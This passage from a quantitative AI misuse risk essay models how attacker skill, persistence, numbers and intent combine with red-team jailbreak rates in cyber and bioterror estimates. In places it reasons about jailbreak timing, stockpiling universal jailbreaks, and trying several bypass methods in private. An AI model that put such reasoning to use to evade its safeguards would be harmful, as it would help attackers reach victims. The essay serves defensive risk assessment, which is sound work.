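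The doubling time matters less. The 4.3 months come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by the research group METR, which estimates the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The estimate is 89 days using only models since 2024 and 196 days going back to 2019. Across these doubling times, the best delay for a half-life of 12 months ranges only from about 11 to 14 months. The estimates are uncertain, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. More importantly, nobody has shown that a model's value to a criminal follows its performance on software tasks.

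How long the attacker should wait can change completely if value doesn't grow linearly. Suppose value doubles each time capability does. Then, with a half-life of 12 months, waiting always increases the expected value and the attacker should never use the jailbreak, which can't be right. If value instead stops growing after the first doubling, the attacker should wait 4.3 months. The essay acknowledges that growth could be slower or faster than linear, but doesn't give the resulting delays.

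The model also limits the attacker to two options, using the jailbreak now or saving it. Its survival formula depends only on time, so the jailbreak decays at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. This leaves out the main reason to save it, which is that using it makes discovery more likely. If a few careful uses barely raised the chance of discovery, the attacker could benefit from the jailbreak now and still have it later. The essay allows for this when it says that some groups may only be limiting their use.

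Attackers may not be strategic at all. The essay's claim that some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks is its author's judgement. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* offers some evidence about a different group, criminals who attack internet users in bulk. Drawing on two million attack signatures, it finds that they put off deploying a new attack until they expect it to be profitable, and update their tools slowly with easy additions. This supports the idea that attackers respond to incentives. But criminals who keep using old attacks because they still work are avoiding effort, which is different from saving a finished attack for a better target.

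Attackers who save a jailbreak for later must also still be active when they plan to use it. In the 200-request example, attackers stay active for an average of 50 days, or about 1.6 months. If they lose interest or get caught at a constant rate, they should use a jailbreak immediately, even if its half-life is a year. With this risk included in the model, waiting is worthwhile only for attackers who expect to stay active for about six months or more on average. Saved jailbreaks are therefore a concern mainly with organised groups and the few individuals who persist that long.

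So some attackers may already have a jailbreak on the day a new model launches. In the 200-request example, they would need 100 days instead of 160. If one attempt in ten starts this way and persistence is exponential, expected successes rise by 23 percent, from 0.0082 to 0.0100 a year. They rise much more if the attackers with saved jailbreaks are also the ones who never give up. One such attempt a year, with a 2 percent chance of success, brings the total to 0.027, more than three times the original figure. But an attacker who never gives up would reach the same 2 percent without a saved jailbreak; it would just take 60 days longer. Nearly all of the added risk in this case therefore comes from the attacker's persistence, and testing the new model against old jailbreaks would do little to reduce it.

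## Choosing how many attackers there are and what they intend

Skill and persistence determine how far a single attacker gets. To estimate yearly risk, an assessor also needs the number of attempts per year and the damage each success would do, which depends largely on what the attacker wants. The 200-request example assumes ten attempts a year, and its risk estimate is proportional to that number.

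Intent is hard to measure because a rare intention can account for much of the harm. In the hospital example, every success does $10 million of damage. Suppose instead that 99 percent of successful attackers want a ransom and do $10 million of damage each, while 1 percent want to destroy as much as possible and do $1 billion each. The average damage per success is then $19.9 million, and about half of that comes from the 1 percent. An investigator who studied 100 of these attackers, picked at random, would have a 37 percent chance of finding none who wanted destruction.

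### Past incidents

There are almost no past cases of the worst harms to count. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that bioterrorist attacks have been very rare. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk, though a loose one. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would only just rule out an annual probability of 6 percent, so estimates of 0.1 percent and 5 percent would both fit that record. The record would also describe people who had no capable AI to help them, while an assessor wants to know about people who do.

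Cybercrime has far more incidents, but the records mostly count victims, and a risk estimate requires the number of attempts. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, ran into this problem when building its December 2025 cyber risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to state spies who steal weapons designs. In each, yearly harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. The models assume that attackers have got past any safeguards, so $g_i$ is 1 in the notation used earlier, and a red team's result would be one more factor in the product.

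SaferAI's most fully documented scenario concerns ransomware groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies. Nobody has a list of such groups, so SaferAI estimated their number by starting with a guess at the total number of ransomware affiliates (criminals who rent the software from its makers and carry out the attacks) and multiplying it by a series of fractions.

| | Low | Central | High |
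|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware affiliates | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Share that are professional groups of about ten | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| Share that target companies of this size | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Share that both steal and encrypt data | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Share that break in through a software flaw | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Groups, after rounding | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The 700 assumes three large ransomware services with 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones with 50 each. These sizes are based on LockBit, which had about 190 affiliates at its height. The low and high estimates vary every share but keep the 700 fixed, so the range from 1 to 40 ignores the uncertainty in one of the bigger guesses, which makes it too narrow. But the shares are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once, which makes the range too wide, and nobody can say whether these two errors cancel.

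The number of attempts per group is even harder to estimate. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which is about 450 per day for each of the roughly 3,000 people SaferAI thinks work as affiliates. SaferAI reasonably concludes that such counts include every phishing email or automated scan, so it counts an attempt only when a group tries to exploit a particular company's system. It then makes three estimates of a group's attempts per year: 150 from the hours ten people have available, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs to get paid to stay motivated. It settles on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

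SaferAI's estimate of 350 attempts a year per group depends on treating a LockBit affiliate as one person. LockBit had about 2,500 victims over four years, or about three a year per affiliate. SaferAI takes this as three or four successes a year per person, divides by a 10 percent chance of success to get 35 attempts, and multiplies by ten people. But when it counts attackers, it treats each affiliate as a whole group. Under that definition, the same record gives about 35 attempts a year per group, well below the bottom of the range. Court records do show two LockBit affiliates with four to six successes a year each, which supports the higher figure, though prosecutors presumably go after the busiest criminals.

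With the central numbers, ten groups make 200 attempts each, 6.4 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. If we keep the success rate and the cost per success the same, the total is about $4 million with the low ends for groups and attempts, and about $1 billion with the high ends. Both extremes are improbable, but the range is this wide even for a common type of crime with years of records.

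### What caught attackers wanted

Companies that run AI models can see some misuse directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state groups, criminals seeking money, spyware sellers, state propaganda bodies and individuals with political aims. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations and was particularly interested in Ukraine and military drones. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole customer data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The report also covers biological misuse and conventional weapons.

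These cases show that people with each of these aims do use AI models, but they don't show how common each aim is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse.

The cases also show that it is hard to count attackers or to give each one a single intention. One attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so a list of misused accounts would have pointed to the victim. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic treats them as parts of one operation, so an assessor could count them as one attacker or several. One affiliate also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The reward programme's records would make this person look like a helpful researcher.

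The total number of attackers includes those nobody caught, and a company doesn't know its chance of catching any given group. If it catches 20 groups in a year and that chance is 50 percent, there were probably about 40. If the chance is 5 percent, there were about 400.

Detection also distorts the apparent mix of intentions. Suppose 900 fraudsters and 100 spies misuse a model, and the company catches half of the fraudsters but only 5 percent of the spies. Its records then contain 450 fraudsters and 5 spies, so spies appear to be about 1 percent of attackers when they are 10 percent. Publication can distort the mix in the opposite direction, because a spy ring makes a more interesting case study than another romance scam. Larger samples, such as the 832 banned accounts discussed earlier, have the same problem.

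Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate catches, and an assessor could try the same with attackers. Suppose a company and the police each catch 75 groups, with 37 groups on both lists. If the two catch groups independently, and every group is equally easy to catch, the estimated total is $75 \times 75 / 37$, or about 152. But we would expect almost the same lists from 400 groups if 100 were careless, with a 60 percent chance of being caught by the company and the same chance of being caught by the police, and 300 were careful, with a 5 percent chance for each. Comparing two lists is still better than counting one, but it misses mainly the careful attackers, who may well be the ones to worry about.

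### Asking experts about cyberattacks

When records are insufficient, assessors ask people to guess, preferably in a structured way. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated how each number in the ransomware scenario would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took so much of the experts' time that SaferAI did it for only that scenario. For all nine scenarios, it also used five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each instructed to answer as a different kind of security specialist.

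According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, simulated experts came close to human experts when estimating the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, with an average difference of 6 percent or less. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent while the number of attackers has no such limit. They also had much less experience to draw on when estimating quantities, since a security specialist has seen many break-ins succeed or fail but has probably never had to count attackers.

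The table gives the estimates for the ransomware groups. The first column is SaferAI's own baseline, and the other two come from the simulated experts. Brackets show the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |

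Going from no AI to the strongest AI raises the central estimate of the number of groups by a factor of 1.8, while the range within any single column spans a factor of more than 12. Some of the uncertainty is the same with and without AI and cancels when the two numbers are compared, so their ratio may be more reliable than either number. That uncertainty does not cancel in an estimate of total harm.

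SaferAI also tested whether its review process would catch false estimates. For one scenario, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve success probabilities, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert for review. They raised the chance that an attacker runs malicious code from 50 to 85 percent and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70 to 90 percent, and cut the chance of collecting useful data from 90 to 25 percent. The reviewer's objections all pointed towards the original values. The first two probabilities seemed a little high to the reviewer, who suggested 60 percent for the first and didn't expect the third step to be much of an obstacle.

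Murray and colleagues conclude from limited evidence that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. They tested one reviewer, who had been warned that some values might be false. The published log covers only the three falsified steps, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer also objected to any of the nine genuine ones. More importantly for attacker numbers, all three falsified values were probabilities of technical success. Nobody has tested whether a reviewer would notice if the number of ransomware groups were changed from ten to thirty.

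An earlier study involving SaferAI gives a reason to be careful with experts' estimates, even on technical questions. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (March 2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in making malware with an AI model's help. They told the experts that the group's chance without AI was 25 percent and that the model could solve hacking puzzles up to a certain difficulty. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood the task. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, the estimates ranged from 40 to 65 percent.

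Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware work is messier than solving puzzles, so the same result meant little. One expert in the first group raised an estimate for one model from 40 to 55 percent after talking with colleagues who had said 55 and 60. The two groups settled on different answers from the same information, so agreement within a single panel may owe more to who spoke first than to the evidence.

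### Asking experts about biological attacks

To estimate the number of biological attackers, Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, starts with everyone who might be able to cause an epidemic alone or in a very small group. Righetti groups people by education and assumes what share of each group could make a suitable virus and how many of those capable people would try each year: 0.3 per million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million for science graduates, and 0.01 per million for everyone else. The last two rates double if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack. Righetti therefore assumes that AI would change the share of capable people who try, as well as the number who are capable.

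Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The survey's question was broader, covering any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

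| Who estimated | Event | Annual chance at baseline | Annual chance with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, median | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The central figures are similar, but they aren't independent. The reviewers could see Righetti's analysis, Righetti is also an author of the larger survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with the smaller one. The ranges better reflect how much anyone knows. The top of Righetti's range with AI is nearly 90 times the bottom, and the corresponding range for expected deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

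The record of attacks could not show how often to expect them in time to be useful. Righetti assumes that an attack has a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, so a 0.15 percent annual chance of an epidemic implies roughly one attack every 130 years. With AI, it would be one every 20 years. Even a decade without an attack would be unsurprising at either rate.

The larger survey also shows how quickly such estimates go out of date. The 1.5 percent applied if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most participants expected to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. An assessor who took the experts' 0.3 percent as the current risk would have used one-fifth of the figure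 their own answers implied.

The experts thought that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their median estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate covers all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much the AI safeguards would achieve alone.

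More evidence can bring forecasters together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters and specialists predicted the results of a trial of how much AI models help people with laboratory work. The superforecasters did better. After participants saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak fell in a much narrower range. They also thought an outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, so they evidently saw other obstacles besides laboratory skill. The risk presumably also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, and a laboratory trial provides no evidence about that. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from reading each other's forecasts.

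### Attackers respond to defences

A more basic objection to every estimate so far is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, look for the weakest target, so a fixed probability of attack may be the wrong kind of number. Risk analysts argued about this when studying terrorism, long before capable chatbots existed.

The US Department of Homeland Security assessed bioterrorism risk with event trees, which assign a probability to every step on the way to harm, including the terrorists' decisions. The US National Research Council criticised this method in its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Terrorists watch what defenders do and choose what best serves their aims, so the council wanted the department to model those choices explicitly.

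Cox made a related criticism the same year, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. The formula in the title has the same form as $N_i \times p_i \times D_i$. One of its problems is that multiplying separate averages ignores the correlations between the factors. Suppose novices have a 5 percent chance of getting past an assistant's safeguards for eleven months of the year, and a 90 percent chance in the remaining month, when a universal jailbreak is public. The yearly average is 12 percent, so an assessor who expects 100 attempts predicts 12 breaches. If attackers save half of those attempts for the month when the jailbreak works and make the rest in the other eleven, there will be about 48 breaches.

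Brown and Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even a perfectly calibrated expert can mislead, because attackers may act on information that the expert doesn't have. Suppose an attacker knows ten ways of asking that might get past an assistant's safeguards, and the developer's experts correctly give each one an independent 10 percent chance of working. An attacker who had to pick one blindly would have a 10 percent chance of getting through. But if the attacker can try all ten in private and go ahead with any that works, the chance rises to $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. The experts' estimate is correct for each method, but it understates the risk from an attacker who can test the methods before choosing one.

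In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues argued that a probability is a sensible way to express a defender's uncertainty about what terrorists will do, whether that uncertainty comes from chance or from somebody's decision. This seems right. In the ten-method example, the correct probability is 65 percent, and the error is using 10 percent instead. But the correct probability changes whenever the defences do, so an assessor who estimates it once and then uses it to compare two sets of safeguards will get the comparison wrong.

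*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a way to estimate the probability of each attack while allowing for attackers who respond to defences. The defender lists the attacker's options and puts probability distributions on what the attacker wants and believes. For each draw from those distributions, the defender works out which option the attacker would choose. The share of draws that lead to an option becomes its probability. The defender then repeats the calculation for every defence under consideration. This lets the estimated number of attempts change when the safeguards change, but the method still needs guesses about attackers' aims, so it doesn't resolve the lack of evidence about them.

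### How safeguards change the number of attackers

Safeguards might deter some attackers from trying. Suppose an attempt costs an attacker $10,000 in time and money, and attackers go ahead only if the chance of success times its value to them exceeds that cost. At a 1 percent chance, only people who value success at more than $1 million will try. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.5 percent, the threshold rises to $2 million. If half as many people meet the higher threshold, attempts fall by half and successes fall by three quarters. An assessor who kept the number of attempts fixed would predict that successes fall only by half.

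The same reasoning works in reverse when AI makes attacks easier. Doubling the chance of success would then quadruple the number of successes, because the better odds would also double the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although one would expect more people to try when success is more likely. The strength of this link depends on the attackers' intent. A gang that lives on ransoms probably responds quite closely to the odds, while somebody driven by a grievance may not. Attackers also can't respond to safeguards they haven't heard of.

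Attackers who aren't deterred may use a different model. In the 200-request example, suppose the work would take 130 days with a weaker model that anyone can download and 160 days with the safeguarded assistant. Sensible attackers would switch to the weaker model, and expected successes would be 0.015 a year. The safeguards would then have reduced expected successes from 0.027 a year by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.3.

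The developer could still truthfully say that its assistant adds nothing to the risk, because attackers would achieve the same 0.015 if the assistant didn't exist. Without safeguards, the assistant would have added 0.012. So the safeguards removed all of the company's contribution but left more than half of the total risk. A company deciding whether to release a model may care mainly about its own contribution, but a government probably cares about the total. Assessors should report both and list the other models they assume attackers can use.

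Anthropic's September report contains a possible sign of such diversion. Apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities, none of its cases involved the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic notes that these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have chosen less protected models, or given up. But Fable launched only in June, so it was available for less than a third of the period, and access to Mythos was restricted. Attackers may also have used these models without getting caught. Each explanation implies a different number of attackers for the next release, and we can't determine from the case studies which is right.

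Strong safeguards can also attract people, since some enjoy the challenge and others want the prize money. Presumably, few of the 339 participants in Anthropic's public demonstration wanted to hurt anyone. An assessor who counted them as attackers would overestimate $N_i$, but ignoring them would also be a mistake, because anyone can use a jailbreak they publish.

In the earlier example, an average of ten out of 10,000 members of the public find a universal jailbreak in a year. Suppose a developer improves its safeguards and halves each person's chance of success, but the system's new reputation for being unbreakable raises the number of people trying to 20,000. The expected number who succeed is still ten. A red team would correctly report that the safeguards had become twice as hard to beat, but criminals who wait for others to publish jailbreaks would have just as many to choose from.

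## Testing how far the result depends on the assumed attackers

By this stage the assessor has guessed the attackers' skill, persistence, number and intent, and some of those guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten. To find out which guesses matter most, the assessor can calculate the risk for one assumed mix of attackers and work out how much of it each type contributes. The assessor can then change the red-team result and the mix separately to see how much each one changes the estimated risk.

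### An example with three types of attacker

Suppose testers get past an assistant's safeguards at a rate of 0.01 per hour, or about once every 100 hours. The assessor expects three types of attacker each year. Casual users succeed at a tenth of the testers' rate and try for an hour. Determined novices succeed at a fifth of the testers' rate and try for 20 hours. Skilled attackers are as good as the testers and try for 500 hours. Someone who succeeds at a steady rate $\lambda$ per hour and tries for $t$ hours has the following chance of getting past the safeguards at least once:

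$$g = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

Harm is measured in serious incidents, so a harm of 0.1 per success means that one in ten successful attackers causes a serious incident.

| | Casual users | Determined novices | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per year ($N$) | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Success rate per hour ($\lambda$) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Hours spent ($t$) | 1 | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of getting past safeguards ($g$) | 0.1% | 3.9% | 99.3% |
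| Harm per success ($h$) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm ($N \times g \times h$) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.199 |
| Share of the total | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The total is 0.203 incidents a year, and two people out of 1,102 account for 98 percent of it.

If the developer improves the safeguards so that testers succeed half as often, expected harm falls by only 8 percent, to 0.186. If the safeguards stay the same, expected harm falls to 0.004 when the assessor assumes no skilled attackers and rises to 0.997, about 250 times as much, when the assessor assumes ten.

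More testing wouldn't narrow the estimate of expected harm much. Suppose the rate of 0.01 came from ten successes in 1,000 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 0.0048 to 0.0184 per hour, which puts expected harm between 0.184 and 0.207. Murray and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis to decide which experiments would reduce uncertainty the most. On that basis, the assessor would look for evidence about skilled attackers instead of paying for more testing.

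### Why the mix matters more than the test

Expected harm is linear in the number of attackers of each type, so a type's share of the total determines how sensitive the total is to that type's number. If a type contributes a share $s$ and the assessor multiplies its number by $k$, the total changes by a factor of $1+s(k-1)$. Skilled attackers contribute 98 percent of the total, so five times as many would multiply it by $1+0.98\times 4$, or about 4.9, while the same increase in novices, who contribute 2 percent, would raise it by only 8 percent.

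The chance of success levels off as the testers' rate rises, because it can't exceed 100 percent. A skilled attacker who tries for 500 hours would get past the safeguards five times on average. Halving the rate cuts that average to 2.5, but 92 percent of skilled attackers would still get through at least once. The testers' rate would have to fall by a factor of seven to halve the total.

This depends on the skilled attackers' persistence and on one success being enough to cause the harm. If skilled attackers gave up after 50 hours, expected harm would be 0.083, and halving the testers' rate would cut it by 44 percent. If the harm took ten separate successes, a skilled attacker's chance of getting them in 500 hours would be 3.2 percent, and halving the testers' rate would cut it to 0.03 percent. Better safeguards would then reduce the risk from skilled attackers by a factor of more than 100,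 far more than any likely error in the estimated number of those attackers. So an assessor has to do the calculation for each harm rather than assume that the mix of attackers always matters more.

The shares are also valid sensitivities only if attackers don't affect one another. Suppose the casual users all try at the start of the year, and any who succeed publish a method that works for everyone. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds is 63 percent. If one does, every novice and skilled attacker succeeds too, and expected harm is 0.3. Averaged over both possibilities, expected harm is 0.264, so casual users, whose share was zero, now account for nearly a quarter of the risk.

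### Finding the riskiest permitted mix

An assessor who doesn't trust any single mix can set limits on the number of people in each group and look for the riskiest mix within them. Because the sum is linear, that mix always lies at an extreme. In the example, each skilled attacker adds as much expected harm as about 2,500 novices, and casual users add none. Replacing a casual user with a novice, or a novice with a skilled attacker, therefore raises the total, so the assessor can find the riskiest mix by making these replacements until the limits allow no more.

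Suppose the assessor is sure that there are 1,102 attackers and that at most 1 percent of them are skilled. The riskiest permitted mix has 11 skilled attackers and 1,091 novices, and its expected harm is 1.14. Raising the limit to 2 percent raises the highest expected harm to 2.23. With no limit, all 1,102 attackers could be skilled, and expected harm would be 109. The calculation is easy because only the extreme mixes need checking, but the result mostly reflects the assumed limit on skilled attackers.

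Evidence for such limits is poor even when there are incidents to count. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. An assessor could defend either figure as a limit, and the bounds would differ by a factor of 30.

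### Changing one input at a time

The most common kind of sensitivity test changes one assumption and leaves the others alone. The table does this for the three-type example.

| Assumption | Range tried | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' success rate per hour | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.186 to 0.208 |
| Casual users | 100 to 10,000 | 0.203 throughout |
| Novices | 10 to 1,000 | 0.199 to 0.238 |
| Skilled attackers | 0 to 10 | 0.004 to 0.997 |
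| Hours skilled attackers try | 50 to 5,000 | 0.083 to 0.204 |
| Harm per skilled attacker's success | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.044 to 0.997 |

The assessor chose the ranges in the table, and they determine which assumptions look important. If the upper limit for novices were 10,000 instead of 1,000, that row would reach 0.591.

Changing one input at a time also doesn't show the effect of changing two together. Righetti tested a combined change in the model of biological attacks by individuals. Raising the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1 percent to 10 percent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising the rate at which capable graduates attempt an attack from 0.03 to 1 per million a year left them below 33,000. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000 a year, more than twice the sum of the separate results.

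AI could plausibly cause both changes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which models harm from catastrophic terrorism, discusses whether AI help with planning would raise the number of attempts by enabling more people to try, or raise the success rate by improving execution. If AI doubled both, expected harm would quadruple, but varying one input at a time would show only a doubling in each test.

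Each group's share of expected attacks can also change as AI improves. In Righetti's estimates for a world without more capable AI, people with doctorates in laboratory biology are fewer than one in a thousand of the people considered, but account for about 70 percent of expected attacks. The model's range is wide mainly because of uncertainty about how many of them would try and how severe the worst epidemics would be. But if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks, multiplying Righetti's central figures gives doctorate holders only about a fifth of expected attacks and science graduates about 60 percent. An assessor who tested the sensitivity of only today's estimate would therefore focus on doctorate holders and overlook the science graduates, who would account for most expected attacks with such AI.

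### Comparing named mixes

An assessor can describe several complete mixes of attackers and calculate the risk for each, instead of varying inputs separately. The next table shows the results for several mixes and the effect of halving the testers' success rate.

| Mix | Expected harm | With the testers' rate halved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs: 5,000 casual users and 200 novices | 0.008 | 0.004 | −50% |
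| Patient novices: 300 novices who try for 200 hours | 0.099 | 0.054 | −45% |
| The original example | 0.203 | 0.186 | −8% |
| Organised crime: 100 novices and 5 skilled attackers | 0.501 | 0.461 | −8% |

Unlike the single example, this comparison shows that better safeguards help a lot if the attackers are mostly amateurs or patient novices, but much less if a few skilled people will keep trying for months. Critics can also argue about a description such as "300 novices who try for 200 hours" more easily than about separate ranges, because it shows which characteristics occur together.

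However, the four mixes don't show how likely each one is. The true figure could easily lie outside their range, since nothing in the table rules out 20 skilled attackers, but readers may assume it lies between the lowest and the highest. The assessor could also pick mixes that make a planned release look safe. Zhang's proposal to write down attacker profiles before testing would help prevent this if the assessor also wrote down the numbers of attackers.

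### Carrying ranges through by simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each guess with a range of values and their probabilities. A program draws a value for every input, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of possible risks instead of a single figure.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 70 percent chance of no skilled attackers, a 20 percent chance of two and a 10 percent chance of sixteen. The average is still two, so average expected harm is still 0.203. But expected harm is 0.004 in 70 percent of draws and 1.59 in 10 percent. The assessor should publish the whole spread, because the average matches only the case with two skilled attackers, which has a 20 percent chance.

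The average can also change when nobody's best guess does. SaferAI's cyber models often use a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. With values of 0, 10 and 100, the mean is 23.3. If an expert lowers the highest value to 40, the mean falls to 13.3, although the most likely value is still 10. Something like this affected the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm. SaferAI gives two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in attackers' way, and they gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones in the estimates without AI.

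The study also includes the most detailed published sensitivity analysis of AI misuse. It measured how much the spread of total risk would change if someone learned the true value of one factor. The four factors, which include the number of attackers and the damage per success, contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

A separate calculation compared how much each factor contributed to the change that AI made to the risk. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase. In the ransomware scenario described earlier, the central estimate for the number of groups rises from 10 to 18 and attempts per group from 200 to 250, so the number of groups accounts for 72 percent of the increase in total attempts. Across the nine scenarios, no factor was consistently the largest contributor, though attempts per attacker never ranked first. This method can't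 identify the weakest guess in a risk estimate, because a factor that AI leaves unchanged has a share of zero, however uncertain its value is.

Neither analysis shows whether the attacker mix matters more than the red team's result. The models leave out safeguards, so they include no red-team result to vary. Each scenario fixes the attackers' tier, from amateurs to state spies, so the number of attackers within a tier varies but the balance between tiers does not. The choice of expert did matter. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, human experts' estimates of how much AI would multiply the risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

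Righetti's survey gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty each kind of assumption adds. The reviewers' typical range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of people able to make a virus. It spanned about a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic, which also depends on how many of those people try and whether the virus spreads, and about a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths.

### When skill, persistence and intent go together

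A simulation that draws each input separately assumes the inputs are unrelated. Suppose there are 100 attackers. Ten are skilled and succeed at the same rate as the testers, while the rest succeed at a fifth of that rate. Ten are persistent and try for 500 hours, while the rest stop after 20. Ten want to cause serious harm and have a 10 percent chance of doing so if they get past the safeguards, while the rest do no harm.

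| How the characteristics combine | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| The ten who want to cause harm are neither skilled nor persistent | 0.039 |
| The three characteristics are unrelated | 0.115 |
| The same ten people have all three | 0.993 |

The number of skilled people, the number of persistent people and the number of ill-intentioned people are each the same in every row, but the risk differs by a factor of 25. Asking experts for each number separately therefore wouldn't distinguish the rows.

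The evidence about which row is closest is mostly opinion. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites Karnofsky's argument that hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, and that AI could give the necessary skills to people who want to use one. Several experts told Righetti that biologists might be more likely than others to attempt an attack, because they know it is an option and have a better chance of success. Righetti therefore assumes that capable people with doctorates in laboratory biology try at ten times the rate of capable science graduates. These views are compatible, because biologists could be more likely than other people to try to cause an epidemic even if almost none of them want to.

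Differences in skill can also make success at one stage of an attack correlate with success at the others. Suppose half of the attackers have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of five stages and the other half have a 10 percent chance. The average chance at each stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the five averages gives a 3 percent chance of completing the attack. The true average is 30 percent, because the skilled half tend to succeed at every stage. Anterola and colleagues define each stage's chance as conditional on success at the earlier ones, which would solve the problem if anyone could estimate those chances accurately. But they acknowledge that their figures don't account for correlation between stages or vary with the attacker's tier.

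In each draw, Murray and colleagues' simulation takes every input from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some draws in which every input is pessimistic. This preserves the connections between one expert's opinions, but it doesn't show whether skilled attackers are also the persistent ones. Calculating separate totals for a few types of attacker, each with its own skill, persistence and intent, is a simpler way to keep these characteristics together.

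### Finding the break-even mix

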